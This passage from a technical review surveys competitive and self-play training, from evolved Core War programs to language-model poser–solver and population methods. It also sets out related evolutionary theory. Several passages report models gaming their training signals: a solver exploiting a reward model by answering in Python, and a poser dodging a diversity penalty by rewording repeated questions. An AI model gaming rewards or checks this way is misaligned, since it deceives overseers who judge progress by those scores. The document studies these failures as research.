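Kumar and colleagues first evolved one program against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 search steps per target. Of the human programs, 89.1 per cent lost to at least one evolved program, and 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one. On average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. Evolution still helped a great deal, since a program the language model wrote without search beat just 1.7 per cent.

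They then ran the multi-round version 96 times, starting from a different human-written program each time. They varied the history length K, the number of recent champions a new program has to face. To measure progress, they played the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written programs. A champion's generality is the share of these programs it beats or ties.

Generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1, where the only opponent is the latest champion. Plain self-play can cycle between strategies under those conditions. However, each round's search in the K = 1 runs began with all the earlier champions in the grid, so an old program could still supply code for new ones after it had stopped being an opponent.

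The champions of different runs also came to behave more alike, though their source code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its fitness against each human program, and these profiles varied less from run to run as the rounds went on. They compare this convergence in behaviour to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

The source code comparison used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise a text. A simple linear model could predict generality from these embeddings moderately well (R² = 0.46), so they contain information about how a program performs, not just about its comments and labels. The convergence in behaviour was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Some of it may be a by-product of improvement, since any two programs that beat nearly every opponent have nearly the same profile.

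### Longer histories, fewer cycles

Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the number of non-transitive cycles among champions by 77 per cent. There would be no cycles if every champion beat all earlier ones one-on-one.

Some cycles remained with K = 10, likely for at least two reasons. The search doesn't always find a program that beats all its opponents. Fitness also comes from battles with all the opponents at once, so a program can score well by outlasting them there and still lose to one of them one-on-one.

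A long history makes the objective change more slowly, though. As in fictitious play, each new champion counts for less than the one before. If no champions drop out, the newest is 1/t of the opponents in round t. This share is a rough measure of how far the objective moves in each round. The shares add up to 1.9 over rounds 2 to 10, but only 2.3 over the next 90 rounds. The objective never quite stops moving, but each further unit of movement takes almost three times as many rounds as the last. Kumar and colleagues say this slowdown partly explains why champions changed less and less within a run. It doesn't explain why separate runs converged.

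If the history is limited to ten champions, each opponent's weight never falls below a tenth. But each new champion then replaces the oldest one, and later programs may lose the ability to beat the dropped champion.

The name Red Queen is debatable here. Van Valen's species never win because their rivals keep improving, whereas the old champions in Digital Red Queen never adapt, so a program that beats them will always beat them. The line of champions keeps adapting, but to its own earlier members. With K = 1 the opposition changes completely every round, which is closer to Van Valen's idea, but this setting also produces the most cycles. The name fits the early rounds best, since with a full history the later rounds increasingly resemble training against a fixed set of opponents. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they evolve only a single line of descent, and suggest that future work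 let many programs evolve at the same time.

### Champions from other language models

Opponents change faster if some of them come from outside the run. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran four copies of Digital Red Queen that exchanged champions after every round. Each copy used a different language model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. An imported champion became an opponent and also entered the grid if its cell was empty.

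With about the same number of language-model calls in total, the four grids together filled 80.6 per cent of the cells and a single run filled 63.0 per cent. Four copies of the same model filled only 59.0 per cent, so the gain came from having different models, not from the exchange alone. The mixed group also produced the most general champions for all four models, but there were few runs and most differences were small. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, average generality peaked at 85.0 per cent in the mixed group, 82.5 per cent in the single-model group and 77.5 per cent when it ran alone. It is less clear which group had the better programs across the whole grid, because Donaghy and Rastogi rank the mixed group first in their table of total fitness but the single-model group first in the caption to their graph.

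### Giving difficult opponents more weight

Core War programs have at most 100 instructions. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats. Their system, FAMOU, scores a program c by

F(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ m(c, oᵢ),

where m(c, oᵢ) measures how well c does against opponent oᵢ and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Li and colleagues describe the opponents and weights as an evaluator that evolves along with the programs. Each new champion joins the opponents with a high weight. The system also doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion finds hardest and scales down the rest. With five opponents at 0.2 each, the hardest goes to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15. This works against the dilution in Digital Red Queen, much as prioritised play did in AlphaStar's league.

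Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two systems that keep their opponents fixed, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. All three ran for 400 search steps with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are average win rates over three runs.

| System | Training opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve did best against the opponents it had trained on, but lost most of its games against new ones, like the specialists in Core War. FAMOU had the advantage of more computation, because it played more games per search step and Li and colleagues gave the systems equal numbers of steps.

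It is also uncertain how much the changing opponents contributed. FAMOU normally ranks programs on three games per opponent, but these scores had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games, so it retests promising programs over 20 games. In single runs with another language model, removing the retests lowered the overall score from 0.52 to 0.39, and keeping new champions out of the opponent pool lowered it to 0.45. Removing all three features gave 0.43, which is better than removing the retests alone. Adding champions may do harm when they are chosen using noisy scores.

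An evaluator can also be a judge instead of a set of opponents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves coding agents together with the language-model reviewers that grade their work. A reviewer stays frozen for each stage of the search, and a challenger replaces it only by scoring better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then discards all grades that depended on the old reviewer. On a software benchmark, the resulting coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for an agent from a search without an evolving reviewer.

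These reviewers succeed mainly by matching the known answers, so they are not quite rivals of the agents. The one adversarial element is that, after a replacement, new candidate reviewers also earn credit for rejecting work that the old reviewer had accepted.

### When both sides keep evolving

In all these systems, old opponents do not change. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) presents GAME, a method that evolves both sides of a contest in turn. GAME uses MAP-Elites to evolve Red strategies against a fixed set of Blue ones. It then selects a varied set of the best Red strategies as opponents for the next generation of Blue, and the two sides keep alternating. It uses random mutations instead of a language model.

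In a battle game with 160 units a side, a clear arms race developed in one of three runs. The share of Red strategies that attacked the weakest enemy archer rose from 0 to 40 per cent over 16 generations, while the share of Blue strategies that healed their archers rose from 1 to 30 per cent. Nothing similar developed in the other two runs, so alternating the sides does not guarantee such an arms race.

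The share of new strategies also fell, from 80 per cent in early generations to 60 per cent in the last ones. Anne and colleagues counted a strategy as new if the other side's strategies ranked in a new order against it. When each generation started without the best strategies of its predecessors, the share stayed at about 90 per cent, but the best strategies were weaker. History length in Core War involved a similar trade-off between strength and novelty.

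Evolving both sides produced better competitors. In a wrestling game between simulated soft robots, robots that evolved against fixed random opponents were under little pressure to become faster, since they could already beat slow opponents. GAME's robots were faster and ranked higher in a tournament, though they covered slightly fewer kinds of behaviour (39 per cent of the grid, compared with 43 per cent). In a card game, GAME's decks were significantly better in seven of ten comparisons with decks that had evolved against a single fixed deck.

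In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) found that the original rule for choosing opponents was no better than picking them at random. They instead ran a tournament and chose strong strategies from it that posed different challenges. In a cat-and-mouse game between small neural networks, this raised the best cat's typical win rate from 42 to 57 per cent. But in all three games they tried, about three opponents were enough to beat every strategy in a final set at least once. They conclude that the games, or the small networks that played them, allowed too few winning strategies for an open-ended race.

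*CodeClash*, a benchmark by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), has two language models compete over 15 rounds, each revising its own program between rounds using records of earlier ones. In Core War, one of the six games, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18 per cent of the time. Across all the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds, but less than a third of those that came straight after a loss. Part of the drop arises because a model loses more often to strong opponents, and it faces the same opponent in the next round. Still, the losing side rarely caught up the way it would in a Red Queen race. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may adapt better.

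The score that the search optimizes also matters. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions of language-model agents, Red and Blue, follow written rules that evolve. In one test, only Red evolved and the search judged it on its own score. Its rules came to favour gathering resources for its own projects, and its score levelled off after seven generations. When both factions evolved and the search judged each on its lead over the other, they settled into swings around parity. Because Blue's rules stayed fixed in the first test, the change of score may not explain the whole difference.

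## Language models trained with and against each other

Digital Red Queen evolved programs without changing the language model that wrote them. Researchers have also trained language models themselves through competition, usually between a poser that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. One model can play both roles, two models can train together, or a population of posers and solvers can compete, with altered copies of strong members replacing weak ones.

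Training a task poser alongside a solver is attractive mainly because the poser can keep writing harder tasks. A solver learns little from tasks it always gets right, so it eventually exhausts any fixed set.

### One model in two roles

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used the same weights for both roles. A special prompt makes the model write a task, and the model then answers the task as it would answer a user. If R(q, a) is the score that a separate reward model gives to answer a for task q, the objective is

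min_P max_S E[R(q, a)],

where the poser's policy P supplies the tasks and the solver's policy S supplies the answers. The poser tries to lower the average score and the solver tries to raise it.

In each round, the poser writes several tasks and the solver answers each one several times. Suppose the answers to three tasks average 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.5, so training makes tasks like the third more likely and tasks like the first less likely. Training also makes answers that scored above their task's average more likely, and both updates change the same weights.

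This objective rewards the poser most for setting impossible or meaningless tasks. Kuba and colleagues added two safeguards, one of which penalises the model in both roles for straying from its starting version. This penalty, which works much like the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, keeps the poser from producing strings of nonsense. Some runs still degenerated; with one reward model, for example, the solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not that helped.

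The other safeguard is a quality score of up to seven points, which the starting version of the model gives each exchange for qualities such as a clear task or a useful answer. Both roles receive this score, so their payoffs add up to twice the score and the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against the original model. Because ties are a separate outcome, the original model would win a third of its comparisons with itself.

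| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Fixed instructions, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
| Fixed instructions, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

Self-play without any existing instructions thus nearly matched training on them. The further gain from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent is about 18 instructions, which is weak evidence that self-play adds much to ordinary training. The model improved most on open-ended conversational questions and got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues attribute the decline to the orderly style of the poser's tasks. Some of those tasks were barely possible, such as creating a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

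### What a poser earns

Later methods mostly reward the poser for tasks that are difficult but that the solver can still solve. Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times and each attempt is either right or wrong. Three rules would reward the poser as follows.

| Solve rate | Failure rate | Failure rate, but 0 if nobody succeeds | Smaller of the success and failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
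| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward equal to the failure rate is equivalent to the zero-sum rule in Language Self-Play, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which tasks have the highest reward. PopuLoRA, which trains a population, uses the rule in the third column. The rule in the last column is close to the one in R-Zero, a 2025 method that trains two models.

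In the third column, a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the poser the highest reward. But a poser that aims for such tasks will often get nothing, because the solver may fail all eight attempts by chance. If the solver's chance of success is p, the poser's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. The rule therefore favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, compared with half under the last rule.

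### Two models in alternation

R-Zero makes two copies of a base model, one to pose mathematical questions and one to solve them. The poser trains against a frozen solver, then the solver trains on questions from the frozen poser. No outside source supplies the answers, so R-Zero uses agreement among the solver's own answers in place of correctness. If four of the solver's eight answers are 12 and the other four are all different, the agreement is s = 0.5 and the poser's reward is min(s, 1 − s) = 0.5. The solver then trains as if 12 were correct. If all eight answers are the same wrong number, s = 1 and the poser's reward is 0, just as it would be for an easy question that the solver always gets right.

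To keep the questions varied, R-Zero also groups those in each batch by their wording and penalises each one in proportion to the size of its group. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the poser could satisfy this rule and still repeat itself, either by bringing back questions from earlier iterations or by replacing a puzzle about chickens and rabbits with one about cars and wheels that requires the same arithmetic. As training went on, the penalty fell, but the share of questions that repeated earlier ones, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 71 to 84 per cent.

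The R-Diverse method stores the questions from all earlier iterations and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare reasoning rather than wording, it uses a language model to turn each question into a short program that solves it, then compares the programs. Old questions also make up 30 per cent of the solver's training set. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

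| Base model | Before training | R-Zero, 3 iterations | R-Zero, 5 iterations | R-Diverse, 3 iterations | R-Diverse, 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion weights | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With the smaller model, R-Zero lost almost all its gains. Removing the memory from R-Diverse lowered its final score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. With R-Diverse, the share of repeated questions fell from 59 to 53 per cent, even though each iteration added more old questions that a new one could match.

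The memory serves much the same purpose as the stored opponents in fictitious play. Li and colleagues ran a version of the biologists' test against rivals from other times, taking 200 questions from each iteration and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The first solver got 55.0 per cent of the first iteration's questions right and 41.0 per cent of the fifth's. The fifth solver scored 60.5 and 50.5 per cent on the same two sets. The questions had become harder and the solver had improved on both old and new ones, which fits escalation better than fluctuation. With so few questions, however, differences of a few points could be chance.

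### Self-play in generated environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again uses one model as both poser and solver, but the poser writes an entire environment instead of a single question. The environment is a Python program that sets up a game or a simulated set of software tools, responds to each action and decides the reward. The poser also writes a hint. The solver plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.

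The poser earns more when the hint makes a larger difference, a quantity that Liu and colleagues call regret:

regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it.

In one environment about audio settings, the solver's average rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, a regret of 0.35. Regret is 0 for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, and for a trivial one, where the solver doesn't need it. Regret alone could reward a guessing game whose hint gives the solution away. The prompt forbids hints that reveal the answer, and regret makes up only 40 per cent of the poser's reward. The other 60 per cent depends on the solver's win rate without the hint, and is highest when that rate is between 40 and 60 per cent.

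To keep the environments varied, the poser also reads documents from outside the training loop, such as science textbooks and web pages, and sees earlier environments that had high regret. Using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Liu and colleagues compared the following versions on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed set of hand-built environments | 53.0 |
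| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |

Without outside documents, the poser at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of diversity, 100 of its environments were equivalent to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 for the full method.

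The comparison makes the versions of SPADE and the GPT-5.5 set look somewhat better than they are, because Liu and colleagues picked each one's best checkpoint using the same eight tests. Most of the improvement came from four sets of generated puzzles, which resemble the training games. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point each. Still, the model learned more than how to play its own games, since its scores rose by 5.4 points on science questions and 4.1 on programming.

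### PopuLoRA's teachers and students

In *PopuLoRA*, Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained populations of posers and solvers, which they call teachers and students. To avoid keeping eight complete language models in memory, they used one frozen base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and gave each member its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the base model's behaviour. An adapter takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the base model.

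The main experiment had four teachers and four students and lasted 200 steps. The procedure is as follows.

1. Pair each teacher with a student. Like AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule, the matchmaking favours opponents of similar strength.
2. Have each teacher write 72 programming problems. A third ask for an input that produces a given output, a third ask for the output of a given program, and a third ask for a function that fits some examples. Python runs the code and rejects broken problems.
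3. Have the student attempt each valid problem eight times, and check its answers by running the code.
4. Update all the adapters by reinforcement learning.
5. Every ten steps, replace the lowest-ranked teacher and the lowest-ranked student with offspring of highly ranked members of the same group.

A student receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The teacher's reward is the student's failure rate, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails and −1 if the problem is broken. If the student always uses the right format and solves the problem in a fraction r of its attempts, its average reward is 1.5r − 0.5 and the teacher's reward is 1 − r. Their interests are therefore directly opposed as long as the student solves the problem at least once. The game as a whole isn't zero-sum, because both receive low rewards when a problem is broken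 or unsolvable.

TrueSkill, a rating system, rates each member and estimates how uncertain that rating is. A teacher wins a match if its problems are harder for the student than the ratings predicted. The ranking subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each rating, so a member with few informative matches can rank below a slightly weaker one with a longer record.

In PopuLoRA, offspring inherit either an altered copy of one parent's weights or a combination of two parents' weights. One kind of mutation adds random noise to a third of the adapter's layers, and one kind of crossover takes each layer from either parent. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, the policy was copied without mutation. PopuLoRA's offspring usually needed 10 to 20 steps to recover their parents' performance, so some could face the next round of replacement before catching up.

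Among the language-model methods here, PopuLoRA comes closest to natural selection. It has variation, heredity and differential reproduction, with about 20 replacements in each group over the run, and its members earn their ratings against one another. However, the reward rules don't evolve, because the rule is the same for every teacher and the same for every student.

### Did copying help?

Castanyer and colleagues compared the population with Absolute Zero, a method in which a single adapter both writes and solves problems. The adapter's problems became simpler, so it soon solved nearly all of them. By step 100, one problem was a function that multiplied a number by three. In the population, the problems became longer and more complex, and students' solve rates rose and fell as the advantage shifted between teachers and students.

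The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive-programming problems, and average scores on ten code and mathematics tests. Where two figures appear, the first is for teachers and the second for students.

| Training | LiveCodeBench | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 14.3 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 16.5 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 16.6, 17.3 | 44.9, 45.4 |
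| Four teachers and four students | 27.1, 27.4 | 44.9, 45.5 |
| Eight of each, after 100 steps | 21.1, 20.9 | 42.6, 42.5 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, and the main text gives slightly different ones. On average, a single teacher and student did as well as the population of eight, even though a pair has no weaker models to replace. Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the teacher and student roles was the main cause of the improvement. The population's clear advantage was on LiveCodeBench, where it scored about ten points higher. The pair did better on several mathematics tests.

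Even the LiveCodeBench result can't confidently be credited to copying. Each adapter received as much training as the single-adapter baseline, so the population received eight times as much (though it took only 80 hours, compared with 61 for the baseline, because the adapters share the base model). None of these comparisons trains four teachers and four students without replacing any of them. The members' scores were very close to one another, but the members trained together and many shared ancestors, so this is weak evidence of how a second run would turn out.

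An experiment without any contest between models gives a fairer test of copying. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to eight learners that worked on the same tasks, and ranked them by their scores on a fixed validation set. Only the training settings mutated, not the weights. They compared this population with eight independent learners with the same computing budget. The average test scores on a set of logic puzzles were as follows.

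| Method | Well-tuned initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying with mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With good settings, copying raised the average mainly by improving the weak learners. The learner that did best on the validation set scored 78.1 per cent on the test, against 78.0 per cent for its independent counterpart. With poor settings, the independent learners improved at first and then deteriorated, while copying let failing learners resume from better-performing ones. Some of PopuLoRA's improvement could likewise have come from rescuing failed adapters rather than from competition.

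### Checking absolute ability

In Go or StarCraft, the rules determine who wins. When language models are trained by posing and solving problems, the answers must be judged some other way. If that judgment is unreliable, the poser and solver can both score well while the solver learns nothing useful.

| Method | Zero-sum? | Rewards difficulty within reach? | What judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
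| Language Self-Play without the quality score | Yes, apart from the penalty for drifting | No | A fixed reward model |
| Language Self-Play with the quality score | No | Only indirectly | The reward model and the starting version of the model |
| R-Zero and R-Diverse | No | Yes | The solver's majority vote |
| SPADE | No | Yes | A program that the poser writes |
| PopuLoRA | No, but close for solvable problems | Yes | Python running the code |

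PopuLoRA has the strongest check, because whether a program returns 7 for a given input doesn't depend on which teachers and students are in the population. A fixed reward model is also independent of the contest, but it can be wrong in ways that the solver learns to exploit, as the Python answers showed. In SPADE, Python runs each environment faithfully, but the model defines what counts as winning. R-Zero and R-Diverse have no outside check during training, so a solver that consistently makes a mistake will learn to make it more often.

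Even an exact checker doesn't ensure progress. Absolute Zero used the same Python checks as PopuLoRA, but its problems became trivial. The checker only checks whether answers are correct, and the poser's reward and the choice of solver determine whether the problems are worth solving.

### Use by leading laboratories

At least one leading laboratory, OpenAI, reports using models from this kind of competition to train its main models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker alongside a varied population of defenders. OpenAI used this attacker in training GPT-5.6, and had used earlier attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.2. The paper's training loop updates both sides by reinforcement learning and has no step that copies winners or removes losers, so it is evidence of co-training in production but not of differential reproduction.

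Xu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that population-based training "has seen little use in LLM post-training", the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Several of them work at Apple, but their experiments used open Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights. They were describing published research, and it remains unknown whether any leading laboratory privately uses the method on its main models.

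## How far the cases amount to frequency-dependent selection

Nearly all the training methods described so far make a variant's success depend on its opponents, but far fewer use that success to determine how many copies of the variant there will be. Frequency-dependent selection requires both, because selection works by changing the proportions of types that exist side by side.

| | Does the objective depend on which variants are present? | Do variants coexist in proportions that matter? | Does the method copy winners and remove losers? | Does absolute ability rise? |
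|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Yes | No, there is one learner | No | In transitive games, but not in the disc game |
| Fictitious play | Yes | Yes, as shares of past choices | No | The average nears equilibrium, but the latest choice stays exploitable |
| PSRO | Yes, in steps | Yes, but a solver sets them | Not in the standard version | Yes, the pool becomes harder to exploit |
| AlphaStar's final league | Yes | Yes, but matchmaking sets them | No | Yes, against outside test agents |
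| Regularised self-play | Yes, until the policy settles | No, there is one learner | No | Yes, until the policy settles |
| Capture the Flag | Yes | Yes, and copying changes them | Yes | Yes, even in tests without opponents |
| KataGo and adversaries in turn | Yes, in steps | The latest adversary gets a fixed 18% of games | No | Against known attacks, but much less against new ones |
| Digital Red Queen | Yes, in steps | Yes, past champions have equal shares | Only among programs that face frozen opponents | Yes, against unseen programs |
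| One poser and one solver | Yes | No, there is one of each | No | Usually, on outside tests |
| PopuLoRA | Yes | Yes, and copying changes them | Yes | Yes, on outside tests |

### Copying and cycles

Selection acts on the Capture the Flag population in addition to learning, whereas AlphaStar's league adapts only because its members learn. If engineers switched off only gradient descent halfway through a run, strong Capture the Flag agents would still overwrite weak ones, changing the make-up of the population. AlphaStar's league would still arrange matches and save copies, but winners would not gain descendants.

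Copying is not enough to make selection frequency-dependent. Suppose type A wins 0.5 points per game from type B, and each type scores 0 against itself. If A makes up a share k of the population, A averages 0.5(1 − k) and B averages −0.5k. A's advantage is therefore 0.5 whether it is rare or common.

The same is true of any number of types in a purely transitive game, because changing the mix of opponents shifts every type's average payoff equally. If the ratings determine win probabilities instead, as in Elo, the mix can change the size of an advantage but not the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues divide games into transitive and cyclic parts. Selection on the transitive part always favours the same types, so only the cyclic part can make a type's prospects depend on which types are common.

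AlphaStar's main agents are a doubtful example of frequency-dependent selection. They did not copy winners, and sets of three almost never formed loops (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so even with copying, selection would have been close to ordinary selection for strength. The Capture the Flag population did copy winners, but its Elo ratings cannot represent loops, so it is unclear how much its selection depended on how common each variant was.

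Outside zero-sum games, being rare can be an advantage in itself. In the standard example, two animals contest a resource of value V. Hawks fight and doves back down, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks, so if C is larger than V, the population settles with a share V/C of hawks. If V is 2 and C is 8, a quarter will be hawks. This mix is evolutionarily stable, which means that a small group playing any other mix does worse than the rest. The equal mix in rock-paper-scissors is not evolutionarily stable, because a small group playing a different mix does just as well as the rest.

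*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes league play and population-based training as the setting for evolutionary stability, and concludes that the share of hawks in a hawk–dove training population will settle at V/C. This is reasonable if payoffs determine which variants are copied, or if each learner can mix the two strategies. But in a league, engineers can keep a frozen hawk at any share they choose.

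Researchers could test directly for frequency dependence by repeating the 1999 lizard experiment with models. They would start several populations, each with a different variant in the majority, and see whether the same variant gains share in all of them. The Capture the Flag and PopuLoRA experiments did not use this design, and their small populations would also complicate the test. One replacement changes a type's share by 3.3 percentage points in a population of thirty, and by 25 points among PopuLoRA's four teachers, so a few lucky matches could outweigh any advantage of being rare.

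### Self-play as a nearly uniform population

Selection and plain self-play come closest in adaptive dynamics, a branch of evolutionary theory about populations whose members are nearly all alike. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, derived its central equation from the births and deaths of individuals. If s is the residents' trait and W(s′, s) is the growth rate of a rare mutant with trait s′ among them, then

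ds/dt = k(s) × ∂W(s′, s)/∂s′ at s′ = s.

The factor k(s) is half the product of the share of births with a mutation, the variance of mutation sizes and the number of residents. It determines how fast the trait changes, and the slope of W determines the direction. Self-play changes a learner's weights v by

v ← v + η∇ᵥφ(v, w) at w = v.

Both rules hold the resident fixed, find a small change that does better against it, and make the changed version the new resident. A population finds such changes by trying random mutants, most of which die out, while a self-play learner uses its games to estimate the slope of the payoff against the resident and moves along it.

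Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, treat self-play as a form of adaptive dynamics. They also prove that in symmetric zero-sum games the match extends to populations with many types, for which the replicator equation and adaptive dynamics are exactly equivalent in the right coordinates.

The disc game shows why. Let m = (m₁, m₂) be the average position of a population of points. Because payoffs are linear, a point v earns φ(v, m) on average. If each point's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff, the average position moves according to

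dm/dt = C(m₂, −m₁),

where C is the covariance matrix of the points, a measure of how spread out they are. A self-play learner at v moves along (v₂, −v₁), which is the same rule without C. The half-rock population, for example, has its average a quarter of the way from the centre to rock. Selection moves that average clockwise, towards paper, as self-play would.

In a population, variation takes the place of the step size. A self-play learner needs no variation, but selection in a population would stop if all the points were identical, because C would be zero.

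Self-play most closely resembles natural selection as described by Dieckmann and Law's equation, but that equation also leaves out lasting coexistence between types. It assumes that mutations are so rare that each mutant has either taken over or died out before the next one appears, so two types coexist only briefly.

The theory covers several species at once, each following its own fitness gradient. In Dieckmann and Law's predator–prey example, the predator may die out, both species may settle at fixed traits, or their traits may cycle indefinitely, depending on the parameters. A poser and a solver that train against each other are in much the same position.

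### Why one lineage cannot branch

Sometimes a uniform population evolves to a point and then splits in two. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, worked out when this happens. Take an invented population of birds, and let x measure how far the residents' beaks are from the best size for the commonest seed. Suppose that a rare mutant with beak y has the advantage

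s_x(y) = (y − x)(y − 3x).

If the residents are at 0.2, a mutant at 0.15 has a positive advantage and a mutant at 0.25 has a negative one, so the population evolves towards 0. Once the residents are at 0, a mutant at y has an advantage of y², which is positive on both sides because unusual beaks can open seeds that the other birds leave. Birds at 0.1 and at −0.1 each have an advantage of 0.08 when rare among the other type, so neither can drive the other out. After that, only mutants outside the pair can invade, and the two types move further apart. Geritz and colleagues call this evolutionary branching.

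A lone self-play learner with these payoffs would also move to 0, since the slope it follows is −2x, but it would stay there. If noise pushed it to 0.05, its opponent would be at 0.05 too, and the slope would push both back. For a split to occur, one type has to stay while another moves away, and a single learner cannot do both. It could at most learn to choose between two styles at random, which is a mixed strategy but not two lineages.

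A population playing a zero-sum game with a single trait can't branch either. In such a game s_x(y) = φ(y, x), and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). Let g(y, x) be the mixed second derivative of φ, taken once with respect to each argument. Differentiating both sides gives

g(y, x) = −g(x, y), and therefore g(x, x) = 0.

Let a and b be the second derivatives of s_x(y) with respect to x and y at the point where the slope vanishes. A type always has zero advantage against itself, so a + 2g + b = 0. Geritz and colleagues showed that a population moves towards the point if a > b, and that mutants can invade once it is there if b > 0. Branching needs both conditions, so it can't happen when g = 0, because then a = −b and a positive b makes a negative. For the birds, a = 6, b = 2 and g = −4, so both conditions hold.

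With two or more traits, some mixed derivatives can be nonzero, and these produce the cycles in the disc game. But two types still can't each invade the other, because one's advantage is the other's disadvantage. Coexistence in a zero-sum game requires at least three types that beat one another in a cycle, and even then their shares may not move towards a stable balance. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that such populations keep orbiting the equilibrium under the replicator equation, and drift away from it if time advances in discrete steps.

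Rectified Nash response avoids this by training policies only on their strengths, which makes them diverge even in a purely cyclic game. Balduzzi and colleagues call the method game-theoretic niching, after the niches that species occupy. An algorithm assigns these niches, whereas the birds' niches come from the seeds.

### AlphaStar as an evolutionary algorithm

*AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) makes the most direct argument for an evolutionary reading of any of these systems. It argues that AlphaStar, as DeepMind unveiled it in January 2019, combined three ideas from evolutionary computation.

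AlphaStar has been described as a case of Lamarckian evolution because it reportedly uses population-based training. It replaces networks one at a time rather than in whole generations, so good networks survive longer and some mediocre ones survive too, which preserves diversity.

They also saw competitive coevolution, since each agent's success depended on the rest of the population. They described self-play as a special case in which the population consists of one solution and its predecessors.

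The third idea was quality diversity, the search for many good solutions of different kinds. MAP-Elites has the same aim in Digital Red Queen. They pointed to the agents' different goals, such as beating a particular rival, and to the final product, a set of complementary agents instead of a single champion.

Arulkumaran and colleagues compare the goal of beating a particular rival to competitive fitness sharing, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed in the 1990s. Under fitness sharing, the programs that beat an opponent split the credit equally. If nine programs out of ten beat X and one beats Y, a win over X is worth 1/9 and a win over Y is worth 1. This rewards rare abilities even when the game is zero-sum, so it adds some frequency dependence that rewarding wins alone does not.

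The evolutionary reading fits the early system better than the final one, which Vinyals and colleagues described later that year. In the final league, engineers wrote the rules that set the opponent mixture, players that lost stayed on as permanent opponents, and exploiters restarted from weights that had never been in the league. There was therefore no Lamarckian inheritance between competitors. Even for the early league, DeepMind's post doesn't mention overwriting losers, so Arulkumaran and colleagues seem to have taken that detail from the general method.

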